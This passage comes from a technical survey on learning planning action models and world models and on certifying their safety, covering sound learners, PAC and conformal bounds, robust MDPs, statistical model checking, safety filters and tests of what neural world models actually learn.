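Le and colleagues hid values at random in trajectories from ten IPC domains. They compared FAMA with PI-SAM, which learns about a fact only from steps that show its value both before and after the action. The paper describes its settings of 0.3 and 0.1 as the probability of hiding a value, but it also uses 1.0 for full observation, so these must be the shares left visible. Both values are then visible 9% or 1% of the time, so PI-SAM should need roughly 11 or 100 times as many steps as with full observation. It needed close to that many to learn the preconditions.

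| Domain | All visible | 30% visible | 10% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| Sliding puzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |

Le and colleagues also measured precision and recall on test steps for models learned from one to ten trajectories. Precision is the share of steps allowed by the learned model that are possible in the true model. Recall is the share of possible steps that the learned model allows. PI-SAM's precision was 1.00 in every domain, as the proof requires, and its recall for preconditions was between 0.80 and 1.00. FAMA's precision for preconditions fell as low as 0.77, in a transport domain with 30% of values visible. FAMA had higher recall than PI-SAM in some of the tests with the fewest visible values, such as 1.00 against 0.94 in Ferry.

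At a precision of 0.77, 23% of the test steps that the model allowed could not run. If each step of a ten-step plan carried that risk independently, about 7% of such plans would run to the end. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a planner does not choose its steps at random. The experiment tested only single steps, so the success rate of whole plans was not measured.

### Comparing sound and complete models

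Aineto and Scala tested their sound and complete models on the harder versions of their four domains. They used half the recorded steps for learning and half for testing, and included failed attempts as well as successes. They measured performance by F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A sound model always has perfect precision and a complete model always has perfect recall, so each model's score depends only on the other measure.

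The complete model generally scored higher early on, but the sound model overtook it as data accumulated. The sound model did better in Blocks, while the complete model was effective in Satellite and in Miconic, a domain about elevators. Aineto and Scala attribute this to how strict the true preconditions are, because they are closer to the sound model when most attempts fail.

The F1-score also depends on how many failures are in the test. The Blocks data contained 66 successes and 882 failures, and the Satellite data 64 successes and 166 failures. A model that allows every action would have an F1-score of about 13% on the first set and 44% on the second. The F1-score also weights false permissions and false refusals similarly, so it is a poor way to choose a model for an agent that must avoid failed actions. Such an agent should use the sound model even where the complete one scores higher.

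### Accurate models that planners cannot use

A planner can fail to find plans even when its learned model is almost perfect. Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM, their learner for effects that occur only in some states, on six of the twelve domains with such effects in a public collection. The other six had features that the algorithm or the planners could not handle. They generated 100 problems per domain, except in Nurikabe, a puzzle in which the planners solved only 52 with the true rules. After Conditional-SAM had learned from some of the trajectories, they gave two standard planners 60 seconds for each test problem and checked the resulting plans with the plan validator VAL. They did not compare Conditional-SAM with another learner.

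| Domain | Test problems solved | Recall of preconditions | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 100% | 0.99 | None |
| Maintenance | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| Miconic | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| CityCar | 25% | 0.99 | Planner ran out of time |
| Briefcase | 16% | 1.00 | Planner exhausted its resources |
| Nurikabe | 0% | Not reported | Possibly long conditions |

The paper reports 19% for Briefcase in its text but 16% in its table. Either way, the learned models for CityCar and Briefcase allowed nearly everything the true models allowed, so lack of data does not explain the failures in these two domains. No planner declared a problem in either domain unsolvable. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the learned preconditions were too complicated for the planners. When several explanations of an effect remain possible, Conditional-SAM has to write out every combination in which the outcome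 is still certain, and the planner must check these combinations throughout its search.

In CityCar, the planners solved fewer problems as the number of trajectories grew. After one trajectory, the model lacked the action for destroying a road, so the search was simpler. Once the learner had seen that action, the model described the domain better, but the planners ran out of time more often. The theorem on approximate completeness guarantees that a plan usually exists in the learned model, but not that a planner will find it within a minute.

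### Numeric domains and goal-directed records

Mordoch and colleagues also compared their numeric learners, N-SAM and N-SAM*, with PlanMiner, which fits formulas to partial and noisy records and gives no safety guarantee. They split 100 problems per domain into 80 for learning and 20 for testing, and repeated the split five times. One comparison covered the yes-or-no preconditions each learner listed. A sound learner never omits a real precondition of this kind, but it may list needless ones, so the remaining question is how many.

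In a delivery domain called Driverlog-L, only 54% of the preconditions N-SAM* listed after 80 trajectories were real, while PlanMiner reached 90% at its best. Some of the extra conditions are harmless, such as the requirement that a truck not already be at its destination. Others rule out useful actions. The model forbids driving an empty truck because the planner that produced the trajectories had never done so. In a domain about planetary rovers, the model lets a rover report its rock data only if it is also equipped to analyse soil.

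The most revealing case is a crafting task based on Minecraft, where the goal is to make a pogo stick. The actions have no yes-or-no preconditions, but both learners made every action require that the agent not yet have the stick. Each recorded run ended as soon as the agent had it, so the data contain no later actions. The extra condition is harmless while the goal stays the same, but it would block any plan that continues after the stick is made. In general, records of people or programs pursuing one goal lack actions taken after the goal is reached, and collecting more of these records does not fill the gap.

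PlanMiner often produced a better list, and in the Sailing domain its yes-or-no preconditions and effects were exactly right after 20 trajectories. Its failures were harder to predict. In Satellite its list was perfect after five trajectories, but by 50 it exceeded its ten-minute limit and returned nothing usable. In Farmland, workers may move only between adjacent farms. With four or more trajectories, PlanMiner missed every yes-or-no precondition there, so its model allowed moves between farms that are not adjacent. It also wrongly learned that moving workers makes farms adjacent.

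The two safe learners differed most when data were scarce. After one Minecraft trajectory, N-SAM* had learned 73% of the yes-or-no effects and N-SAM had learned none, because N-SAM leaves out an action until it has enough independent observations of it. After 40 trajectories, N-SAM* had learned 100% and N-SAM 97%. The planners and the plan checker in these tests used a numerical tolerance of 0.1, so a plan that passed might still slightly miss an exact numeric requirement.

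### Giving up the guarantee to cope with noise

Several learners accept records that would make a cautious learner unsafe. NOLAM learns from noisy trajectories, and LatPlan and ROSAME-I learn from images, but Mordoch and colleagues point out that none of the three guarantees that plans will run. OHCAM, from *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), handles both noise and conditional effects.

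OHCAM scores each hypothesis about an effect. Each wrong prediction multiplies the score by a fixed factor below 1, and each condition in the hypothesis multiplies it by another, which favours simple explanations. Suppose the two factors are 0.1 and 0.2, and a medicine causes an allergic reaction only in patients with both a rare blood type and asthma. The record contains one such patient, who reacted, and others with just one of the traits, who did not. The hypothesis that the medicine never causes a reaction makes one wrong prediction, so it scores 0.1. The true hypothesis makes none but has two conditions, so it scores 0.04. The learner therefore treats the reaction as noise. After a second such patient reacts, the scores are 0.01 and 0.04, and the learner switches to the true hypothesis.

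This scoring protects the learner from a single misreading, but it may also leave the model unchanged after a single real reaction. The number of reactions needed to change the model depends on the two factors, which the designer has to choose without knowing how rare the important effects are.

Unlike Conditional-SAM, the method also does not need a known limit on the number of conditions. For each fact, it starts with the hypotheses that an action never changes the fact, always makes it true or always makes it false. It adds a condition only where this could improve on the best score so far. To collect data, it simulates short runs under its current hypotheses and chooses an action for which they predict different outcomes. In the paper's main example, a robot wipes a plate that has a soda can on it and knocks the can off. Once the robot has learned this effect, it can plan to move the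 can first.

The paper reports tests on six benchmark domains and two robot-arm tasks. OHCAM's models solved substantially more tasks than the other learners' models, even with noisy observations. But OHCAM chooses actions to settle disagreements between hypotheses, which would be unacceptable with the medicine because nobody should give a patient a drug for that reason.

### Models written by language models

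A language model can write an action model from a text description, or write a program that computes the next state, without any recorded trajectories. The soundness proofs do not cover such a model, because its preconditions come from general knowledge rather than recorded successes. That knowledge can greatly reduce the data needed, but a language model is unlikely to require a waiting package at B before a truck can leave A, so it would be wrong about the depot with the gate.

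One way to judge a written model is to run its plans and count how many reach their goals. If the model is fixed before the test and 59 plans for independently drawn problems all succeed, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on such problems is at most 5%. Success on a well-known benchmark is weaker evidence about a new domain, because the benchmark's rules may have been in the language model's training data.

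The calculation changes if the language model keeps revising its program until it fits the recorded examples. A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates. By the union bound, it takes about 111,000 independent examples to guarantee with 95% confidence (ε = δ = 5%) that every such program that fits them all is wrong on at most 5% of new cases. Testing the final version instead needs only 59 fresh problems.

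A planner could also search with a simple written model and discard any plan that the learned sound model does not allow. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, since it only requires following the plan's steps and confirming that each step's preconditions hold. The plans that pass would be as safe as plans found with the sound model, whatever mistakes the written model contains. In domains such as CityCar, where the sound model was accurate but too complicated to search, this might recover some of the plans that the planners missed.

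## Certificates computed from a particular dataset

The earlier theorems fix a sample size in advance that is large enough for the worst case. Someone who already has a dataset can instead compute the guarantee it supports, even if that guarantee is weak.

### From counts to a worst case

Suppose a truck attempted the same icy drive 100 times and succeeded 90 times. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence range for the true success probability of

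0.90 ± √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 100)) = 0.90 ± 0.136.

A plan that repeats this drive ten times succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the point estimate is right. But the true probability for each drive could be as low as 0.764, so the record certifies only 0.764¹⁰, or about 7%. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to 0.90 ± 0.0136 and the certified probability rises to about 30%.

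Real plans have many states and choices, so the calculation needs a more general form. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities, just as SAM+, the learner for random effects, gives each effect a range. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes planning in such a model as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent called nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent within the ranges.

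Robust dynamic programming solves this game by working backwards from the goal. Suppose a drive can end at the depot, in a delay or in a ravine, and that earlier steps of the calculation gave the chance of completing the delivery from each outcome.

| Outcome | Chance of completing the delivery | Range of probabilities | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Delay | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
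| Ravine | 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst-case calculation first gives every outcome its lowest probability, and these add up to 0.76. It then assigns as much of the remaining 0.24 as possible to the worst outcome, the ravine, which reaches its upper limit after gaining 0.09. The other 0.15 goes to the delay. The worst-case value of the drive is therefore 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.82. The algorithm does this for every action, keeps the action with the highest worst-case value in each state, and repeats until the values settle. As with SAM+, this worst case is a guarantee only if all the ranges contain the true probabilities.

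This procedure assumes that nature's choice for one action doesn't restrict its choice for another, a property called rectangularity. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the resulting policies are generally very conservative, because separate worst cases rarely occur together. In its example, wind may push a drone into an obstacle on its left or its right, but is unlikely to do both.

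Suppose the truck's plan uses ten different drives, each with 90 successes in 100 attempts. For all ten ranges to hold with 95% confidence, each is allowed only a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This reduces the lower end of each range to 0.727 and the plan's certified figure from 7% to 4%. If an engineer knows that all ten roads are equally icy, so that the drives share one success probability, the engineer can pool all 1,000 attempts. The lower end is then 0.857 and the certified figure 21%. This fivefold gain depends entirely on the engineer's assumption, so the 21% may be wrong if one road is much icier than the others.

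The method also requires knowing which state the agent is in. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) notes that when part of the state is hidden, robust dynamic programming must work on beliefs about the state, which limits it to small problems. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to more complicated goals, expressed as rules about whole runs, such as returning to the depot repeatedly and never entering a closed zone. They also derive probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

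### Statistical model checking

Model checking determines whether a system satisfies a formal property, or computes the probability that it does. Statistical model checking uses simulated runs to do this when the system's transition probabilities are unknown. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) presented what they call the first practical algorithm with PAC guarantees on the probability of reaching a goal in an MDP without a limit on the number of steps.

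Their algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable probability of reaching the goal. It simulates runs, favouring actions that look promising, and counts the outcomes. For each outcome it has seen, it takes the low end of the Hoeffding range for that outcome's probability. These low ends add up to less than 1, and the algorithm counts the remaining probability as certain failure when computing the lower bound and as certain success when computing the upper bound.

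In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability ½ each. After five attempts, one of which reached the goal and four the dead end, the margin of error at 90% confidence is 0.48. The dead end therefore has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the probability of success drops from 1 to 0.68. After 500 attempts, the bounds on success are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

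A simulated run can also get caught in a loop, and the algorithm must then decide whether there is a way out. Ashok and colleagues assume that every possible transition has probability at least p, for some known p. If an action in the loop can lead out, the probability that n attempts at it all miss the exit is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure bound. For p = 0.01 and a tolerated error of 0.1%, 688 attempts at each action in the loop are enough.

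Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a person who tosses a coin until it comes up heads. The probability that the person eventually succeeds is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, and any finite series of tails is consistent with both cases.

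Knowing how many outcomes each action has is much more useful than knowing p. Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems. With the number of outcomes known, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.01 on 15 problems. With only p known, it fell below 0.1 on six and did not narrow on five. But for a real truck, someone has to supply the number of outcomes, and if they forget the ravine, the bounds will not account for it.

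### Better ranges from the same data

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that using Hoeffding's inequality requires many more samples than necessary. The inequality gives the same margin whether an event happens half the time or almost always, although frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less. The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower because it uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts. The paper also allocates less of the tolerated error δ, or none of it, to actions whose exact probabilities don't affect the answer. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

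Many of these procedures have another flaw, which invalidates the guarantee. They sample, compute a range, and sample again if the range is too wide. A 95% confidence range is reliable when the sample size is fixed in advance, but a person who computes one range after 100 attempts and another after 200 has two chances to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some true probabilities, an endless series of standard ranges at high enough confidence is certain to include one that misses the true value. They report that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs in most earlier work on the problem.

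Ashok and colleagues avoided the mistake in their paper by assigning half of δ to the first round of calculation, a quarter to the second, and so on. But Kueffner and colleagues found that the original code did not divide δ properly, which shows that a certificate also depends on the software that computes it.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are series of ranges that all contain the true value with probability at least 1−δ, however long sampling continues. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler for each candidate success probability. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the candidate at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 20 units in a fair game is at most 1/20. So if the method rules out a candidate when its gambler reaches 20 units, it has at most a 5% chance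 of ever ruling out the true probability.

For example, suppose a drive succeeds on every attempt and the candidate probability is 50%. A gambler who starts with no opinion about the true probability has 2ⁿ/(n + 1) units after n successes. This is 16 units after seven successes and about 28 after eight, so the eighth success rules out 50%. Someone who had decided in advance to make exactly five attempts could rule it out after five successes, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Being free to stop at any time therefore requires three more attempts in this example.

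For the truck with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the methods compare as follows at 95% confidence.

| Method | Lowest success probability | Ten drives | Valid if sampling stops when the result looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.900 | 35% | No guarantee |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.824 | 14% | No |
| Confidence sequence from the gambler above | 0.772 | 7.5% | Yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.764 | 6.8% | No |

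So the confidence sequence gives a slightly better figure than Hoeffding's inequality in this case, even though its guarantee is stronger.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models and report that theirs needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art, Ashok and colleagues' method. That figure uses whichever method did best on each model. The best single method needed 1.3 times as many samples as that, so a user who switched to it from Ashok and colleagues' method would need about 38 times fewer samples.

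These methods choose where to sample next, and Kueffner and colleagues' method deliberately explores unsafe states, which is harmless in a simulator. With a fixed dataset, one can still compute the ranges but can't collect more data where they are too wide.

### Limiting the chance of a large total cost

Many safety rules limit a total, such as the hours a vaccine spends unrefrigerated. Limiting the average total still allows it to be dangerously high on rare occasions. If a vaccine stays refrigerated on 99 trips and spends 100 hours unrefrigerated on the next, the average is one hour. A chance constraint requires the total to stay within a limit with at least a stated probability.

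Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compute an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the budget, using a state that includes the remaining budget. Suppose a vaccine has a budget of three hours in the heat, and each of two drives takes one hour if the road is clear or two if it is blocked. If the first road is clear, two hours remain, which is enough for the second drive even if that road is blocked. If the first road is blocked, only one hour remains, so a second blocked road would exceed the budget. If the data show that each road is blocked with probability at most 0.2, whatever happened before, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

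Their algorithm needs a simulator that returns independent next states for any state and action, and a known limit on how many different next states each action can have. It works as follows:

- It draws the same number of next states for every state and action, and records how often each occurred.
- Around each set of observed frequencies, it forms the set of all probability distributions that could plausibly have produced them.
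- It rounds costs up and the budget down, so that rounding can't hide a violation. It also reserves part of the budget for costs beyond a finite horizon.
- Working backwards, it computes the highest violation probability for each state, remaining budget and time.
- Among the policies whose bound is below the allowed probability by a safety margin, it returns the one with the best estimated reward. If there are none, it reports the problem as unresolved.

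The plausible distributions can include outcomes that never appeared in the data. With 12 states, 12 actions, at most three outcomes per action and δ = 5%, an outcome absent from 1,000 draws may still have a probability of about 2.2%. Each set is also valid for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the certificate remains valid even though the planner tends to choose overrated plans.

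Lu and Yi prove that the total number of samples that is enough is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

|S|·|A|·(H³/ε² + H/ρ²).

Here H is again the effective horizon, and ε is the tolerated shortfall in total reward. With probability at least 1−δ, the returned policy satisfies the original constraint and earns at most ε less than a comparison policy, plus any error from imperfect planning. The comparison policy is the best one in the planner's list whose violation probability, after rounding, is below the limit by at least ρ. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method that covers all such problems can need fundamentally fewer samples.

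The first term accounts for the samples usually needed to learn to earn a good reward, and the second for those needed to certify safety near the limit. For H = 50, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, both equal 500,000. So demanding safety with high probability needn't raise the number of samples by much. But the theorem assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, and Lu and Yi don't claim that this search is fast.

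They tested the method on a simulated power network with 14 nodes and a battery. The total overload could exceed a set threshold with probability at most 15%. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in its class in every trial. A comparison method that enforced the same 15% limit by bounding the average overload returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with a million, its policies had a slightly lower reward, 4.455 against 4.464. The average is a crude substitute because guaranteeing the 15% limit from it alone requires keeping the average overload below 15% of the threshold.

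Certifying one finished policy can take far fewer runs than certifying a model for all policies. Lu and Yi's second algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, then tests it on fresh runs. For one constraint, a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, the test takes 2,952 runs, regardless of the number of states. If the limit on violations is 15%, the policy passes when at most 12.5% of the test runs violate the constraint.

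### Turning held-out errors into a margin

Interval MDPs require a list of states whose outcomes can be counted. A neural network that predicts positions or camera images almost never receives exactly the same state twice. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by using only the size of the model's errors.

Suppose a fixed model predicts where a truck will be one minute later. We measure its error on each of 99 drives held out from training and sort the errors by size. If these drives and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error with probability at least 90%. If we draw a circle around the new prediction with that held-out error as its radius, say 0.8 metres, the circle will contain the truck with the same probability.

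In general, with n held-out cases and a tolerated miss rate of ε, the radius is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, in the sorted list. The list must be long enough to include that position, so a miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. The proof requires no assumptions about how the model works, so it also covers an inaccurate model, which gets a larger circle.

A planner can use the circle as a margin by rejecting any path whose predicted position comes within 0.8 metres of an obstacle. But if a path has ten predictions and each circle misses on 10% of drives, the misses could fall on different drives, so that every drive has one. One solution is to record only the largest of the ten errors on each held-out drive and use the 90th smallest of these as the radius. All ten circles then contain the true positions with probability at least 90%.

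### What the average leaves out

The 90% is an average over possible new drives and possible sets of held-out drives, so an unlucky held-out set gives too small a radius. With 99 held-out drives, the share of new drives that the chosen radius covers has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 86%. A user who wants a PAC guarantee can take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the drives are i.i.d., that radius covers at least 90% of new drives with 97% confidence, by a binomial calculation.

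A larger problem is that the average can hide a situation in which the margin never works. Suppose one drive in ten is on ice. A radius that covers every dry drive and no icy one still covers 90% of drives, but a driver who can see ice on the road cannot rely on that figure. Separate held-out sets for dry and icy roads would fix this case, but someone has to think of ice and record enough icy drives.

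A planner that steers the truck away from the roads in the held-out drives, or a change such as the bridge closure, can also break exchangeability. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, but it requires the new case to come from the same distribution.

### Adjusting the margin while the system runs

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops this requirement by changing the margin after each observation. The user chooses a target miss rate and a step size. The method lowers its working miss rate after each miss, which enlarges the next region, and raises it after each hit, which usually shrinks the region.

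With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. One miss cancels four hits, so the working rate can stay steady only if one region in five misses. If misses continue, the working rate falls to zero or below, and the next region can't miss because it includes every possible outcome. For these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. After 100 steps it could be as high as 37%, but after 1,000 it is at most 21.7%.

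This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. But it limits only the share of misses over time, not when they occur, so they may all come when the truck is closest to an obstacle. A useless method could achieve the same average by giving a region that includes everything four times out of five and an empty region the fifth time. The adjustment also comes only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss causes a crash.

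### A safety filter that measures its model's errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies this method to robots that learn a world model from camera images. The model compresses each set of images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state. A second network scores each latent state by estimating whether the robot can still avoid failure. If the score for the next predicted state is too low, a safety filter replaces the planned action with a safer one. But the second network learned from runs simulated by the world model, so it can share the model's errors.

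Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next images once they arrive. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius. The filter then searches within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety estimate and acts on it. Calibration runs set an upper limit on the radius, because states too far from the prediction may be physically meaningless.

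Cao and Bansal first simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as in its training data. Two existing filters were tested: UNISafe, which measures disagreement among several models, and ACoFi, which measures whether the safety estimates are consistent with one another. Neither signal responded enough to the extra speed, and the car crashed with either filter. UNISafe's models all made the same error, so their predictions agreed. The distance between predicted and inferred states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away in time.

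In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data contained 1,714 safe runs and 1,286 failures. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the other methods. When Cao and Bansal changed the time between predictions or delayed the images, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures, partly because it stopped the arm so often that many tasks remained unfinished. That may be acceptable where a failure is much worse than a delay.

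In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Its world model had learned from 350 successful and 150 failed runs. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successes and 20 failures with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the images arrived ten steps late, the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

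These results support using observed prediction errors as a warning signal, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even if a filter had rescued all 20 failures in one condition, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 14% under the exact zero-failure bound. The replays also used recorded actions, so they did not test how a controller would respond after the filter intervened.

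Cao and Bansal also prove a bound for their filter. With the hardware settings, there is a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of steps, where T is the number of steps in the run. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that is 56% of steps. The stricter simulation settings give a fraction of 0.30 + 17/T with 95% probability. Both bounds apply to errors in latent states and do not limit how often the vase falls or the tomato misses the bin. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

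They also acknowledge that filtering can violate the assumption behind their bound. The calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, but when the filter intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements that the calibration runs may not contain. Recording new calibration runs with the filter on would add such movements. However, if the new runs change the radius, the filter will intervene at different moments and the runs will change again. Developers could instead fix the radius and test the complete robot on fresh, independent runs. If none failed, the zero-failure bound would put an upper limit on the robot's failure rate under those conditions, whether or not the calibration was valid.

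## Tests of neural world models and of agents' implicit models

A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, not as a list of preconditions and effects that a researcher could compare with the true rules. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now apply the term "world model" to predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Even a policy, which only chooses actions, can be viewed as containing an implicit model. Researchers can find out what such a system has learned by comparing its predictions with reality, or by giving an agent goals and inferring from its choices what it must know.

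### Valid turns from a wrong map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a compass direction for each street. The transformers learned to predict the next direction without being given a map.

The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A simple program could also read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal numbers more than 90% of the time.

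However, a test of single turns can miss serious errors. In one variant of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Its error appears only in a series of moves long enough to overfill a column.

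Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination have the same legal continuations, so a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the network always does this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, one trained on shortest routes with some variation added scored 0.05, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

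They also drew the street map that best explained each network's routes. The maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To rule out occasional errors as the cause, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the random-walk network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

None of this matters to a passenger as long as the taxi follows the network's directions. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the proposed turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 symbols, and only about a third of routes that long would have had a detour, so most routes with a detour seem to have failed.

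The 99% figure was a correct estimate for undisturbed routes. Detours leave the streets unchanged but produce sequences of turns that are rare in shortest routes. The random-walk network was trained on such sequences, and 74% of its routes were still valid when three-quarters of the turns were random detours. Random routes are therefore better training data than shortest routes for a network that has to cope with disturbances.

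These were small networks by today's standards. The same study gave seating puzzles to large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 on whether it made the same judgements from different sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans. Finding out whether current systems would do better requires new tests. All tests of this kind need the true map or rules for comparison, which are available for Manhattan and for puzzles but usually not where a certificate would be most useful.

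### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, so its typical error was less than 1% of the spread of the positions.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that follows. A network that has learned this should also use those quantities when it learns something new from a few examples. The researchers tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe:

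- They invented 100 new quantities, each a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities.
- They trained a copy of the network briefly on a small set of examples of each quantity.
- They compared its predictions for other orbits with those of a reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

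They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three omitted the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time for the reference model, so the search program did not cause the errors.

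The researchers also trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello and later had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had retained roughly the information about the board needed to predict a legal move.

This is dangerous for planning. Suppose a truck can make its next drive with either a full tank or a nearly empty one. Training a network only to predict which drives are possible next does little to make it distinguish the two states. If it treats them as the same, it may predict that the truck can complete a plan of five drives even though the truck would run out of fuel on the third.

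The network can still predict orbits well despite the orbit results, so a certificate that covered only the next position, for solar systems drawn from the same distribution, could be valid. But the probe shows that accurate positions don't guarantee accurate answers about other quantities, and a planner would need those answers if its goals changed.

It is less clear why the network failed, which is the central question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Vafa and colleagues themselves point to earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. That network had less to learn because its designers had assumed more, just as the cautious learner has less to learn because it assumes that preconditions are plain lists.

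### Holding back the strongest storms

A test set that resembles the training data cannot show how a network handles events more extreme than those it was trained on. Developers can test this by leaving the most extreme known events out of the training data and running the network on them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* A weather model is a world model without actions, since it predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The researchers trained several versions of a network called FourCastNet, including one on all the data and one on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. These two versions were about equally accurate for global weather in general,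 but the one trained without the stronger storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either version, because very strong cyclones cover a small part of the globe for a small part of the year.

Other versions of the network were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin. They retained some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, which suggests that the network could apply knowledge of strong storms from one basin to another better than it could extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

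This is good evidence about a way of training networks, but only indirect evidence about the network that is eventually used. That network will have been trained on every recorded storm, so the concern is how it handles a storm stronger than all of them, for which there is no test case. Unlike Cao and Bansal's safety filter, the method also requires someone to think of the right kind of extreme and to have examples of it.

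### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Some agents receive a goal and act without making any predictions that anyone could test. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at enough goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment.

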